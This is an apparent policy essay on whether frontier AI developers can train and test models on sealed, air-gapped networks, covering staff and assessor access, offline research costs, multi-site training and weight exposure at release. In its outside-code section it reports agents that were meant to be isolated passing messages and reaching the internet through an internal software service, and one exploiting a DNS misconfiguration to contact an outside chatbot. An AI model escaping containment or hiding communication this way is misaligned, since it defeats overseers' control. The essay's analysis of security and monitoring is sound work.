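OpenAI has good reason to see how a model behaves in real work before selling it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited staff use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests and improve its monitoring, and then restored limited access. On an SL5 network, staff could still use a model on internal copies of their code and messages. But they couldn't see how it behaves on the live internet, so some failures would probably first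 appear after release.

The stage reviews mainly assess whether a model will misbehave or help an attacker. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. These reviews would be a natural place to ask whether the company and the country could accept the result if the model moved to the next stage and a foreign state copied it there.

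Some outsiders also need to see unreleased models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations that began evaluating its models and safeguards in November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Government testers can get a model up to 30 days before release. A sealed network can accommodate these people because they are few and can come to the building. OpenAI already gives its assessors a secure environment on site.

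Selected customers are harder to accommodate. Anthropic's partners use Mythos to find flaws in their own software, so they would have to send their code into Anthropic's sealed network or do without the model. Few banks would want to hand over all their code. In 2026 Anthropic kept some models from most customers, but a model that even a few dozen organizations can use over the internet is not in a sealed network.

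The second premise is therefore true of models in training and mostly true of models that only staff and testers use. It stops being true once the company gives customers early access.

### Can researchers work offline?

OpenAI has tried partly sealing its research network. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused any use of frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI reported that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of workloads were still on hold in mid-August. Its monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covered. In October, the company announced that it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off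 internet access for frontier model training*).

OpenAI still released new main models in September and November, so the delays did not stop its progress. Rebuilding systems in a hurry probably caused part of the delay. Some employees had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). A company that planned for isolation from the start would avoid some of this delay.

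But a full air gap would disrupt a company's work more than OpenAI's new measures, which mainly keep its models from getting out. The SL5 draft would also move researchers' own computers onto the sealed network, because a spy could otherwise get in through them. AI Frontiers warns that this kind of isolation could slow development and put off recruits who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture. If isolation slowed research by a tenth, the figure in Aschenbrenner's argument for security, a company would fall about five weeks further behind an unsealed competitor each year. That is less than one release cycle, but the delay would add up over several years.

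**Outside data** is a manageable problem because it mostly flows inward. The main burden would be the human review that the SL5 draft calls for when the automatic scanner flags something. Suppose a company brings in 10 billion web pages and the scanner wrongly flags one in a thousand. At 500 pages per person per day, checking all 10 million flagged pages would take 80 people about a year. But the draft lets companies review only a sample, and they can discard most flagged web pages because other pages contain similar information.

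Live information is harder to replace. Some training tasks teach a model to search the web, but in a sealed network it can search only saved pages. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls its approach "building an offline world". A saved copy of the web is probably enough for learning to search, but not for tasks that depend on today's news or on how a real website responds.

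**Outside code** has caused more trouble. Researchers constantly install software written by others, and OpenAI used an internal service called Artifactory to supply it. In July, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used this service to exchange messages, by writing files to it, and to get onto the internet.

In September, another agent exploited a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that matches website names to network addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

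A real air gap would have blocked both routes to the internet. New software would arrive on inspected drives or through a one-way link, and the network would have no connection to an outside chatbot. The agents could still have used Artifactory to exchange messages, since those messages stayed inside the company. Researchers would have to wait for new software to pass inspection, although a large stock of approved software inside the network would reduce the delays.

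**Transfers between sites** may be the most serious obstacle. When a company trains one model at several sites, each site calculates changes to the weights from different data, and the sites then combine their changes. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, one full set of changes takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Under the SL5 draft, the company would have to move that much data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

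A courier could carry 5.6 terabytes on a single drive, but the delay could make training much less effective. If the sites went from combining their changes once a minute to once a day, they would do it 1,440 times less often.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that daily exchanges might work for some reinforcement learning, but they call this speculative and accept that training across several sites may be infeasible. They are also unsure whether encryption could make long-distance links safe enough to relax the rule. A company that trains each model at one huge site avoids the problem, but Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centers.

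The draft would also slow some safety research. A scientist studying how a model computes its answers might normally run dozens of small experiments in an afternoon. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so she would have to get each new piece of code tested and signed before running it.

A sealed network also needs its own chips. Without the seal, a company can move chips from research to customers when demand rises. Chips behind an air gap can't serve the public during busy hours, and chips from the public service would presumably need inspection before they could join the sealed network. The company would have to buy more chips or accept slower research.

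The third premise is therefore plausible for a company with one large training site and years to prepare, but nobody has shown that frontier research can keep its pace on a fully air-gapped network.

### The day of release

To sell a sealed model, a company has to copy its weights from the enclave to its public data centers. A thief can then target the least secure copy. The model is no less dangerous in a foreign state's hands than before, so if the company sealed it because losing it would be a disaster, the company needs some reason to think the loss has become acceptable.

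Sometimes the theft of a model will do less harm by the time the company releases it. A newer model may have replaced it inside the company, or foreign developers may have caught up. GE's bomber engine shows that a government can accept temporary secrecy instead of lasting secrecy. But releasing a model mainly because customers are waiting doesn't make its theft any less harmful.

The company could instead keep its strongest model inside the sealed network and sell a smaller model distilled from it. A thief who broke into the public service would then get only part of the stronger model's ability. Customers would still have a model to use, but some would switch to a competitor that sold its full model.

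Sales revenue is the main reason to doubt that companies will withhold their best models for long. A company can use a model for research and sell it at the same time. So even if the SL5 draft is right that a model which automates research is worth more inside a company than on sale, that alone is no reason to withhold it. Withholding it makes commercial sense only if selling it would cost the company more than it brings in, for example by helping rivals or using chips that the researchers need.

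Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anthropic would lose a tenth of its revenue by keeping its newest model to itself. At its third-quarter pace, that would be $1.7 billion every three months. For this to make financial sense, keeping the model from rivals and freeing chips for research would have to be worth at least that much, minus whatever Anthropic saved by serving fewer customers.

Companies that have held back models have mostly cited safety. Anthropic cited it when it delayed its Mythos-class models, and again for its present hold on general releases. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after determining that the model's hacking abilities might be critical. No company is known to have kept its best model from customers for years to protect a research advantage, though outsiders might not find out if one did.

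AI Frontiers expects companies to have more incentive to withhold models as the models approach human-level performance at technical work. If that happens, the sealed network will fit AI companies better, but outsiders will know less about what is inside it. The Cipher Brief warns that foreign hackers could know more about American internal models than US officials do. A company that seals its strongest models for long periods would therefore need inspectors or cleared officials who can see them.

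### Which differences would remain

While a model stays on the sealed network, unvetted customers can't use it, and outsiders can't distill it through a public service. Its weights stay at a few known sites instead of dozens around the world. Frequent releases also matter less, because an inspector can approve the network once and the company can then train several models on it.

A sealed research network only postpones these differences until each model is released. The model is then exposed to customers, distillers and foreign data centers, although the next one may already be inside the network. Training methods can stay protected for longer, since a company can sell a model without publishing how it trained it. They remain secret only until a rival rediscovers them or an employee takes them elsewhere.

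Even at the start, a sealed network would leave other differences in place. A privately trained model would still be ineligible for classification, however well the company guarded it. Many of the researchers would still be foreign citizens, foreign investors would still own shares, and the government would not automatically pay for the network. The company does have one reason to pay for it that a shipyard lacks, because the network would also make it harder for the company's own models to escape.
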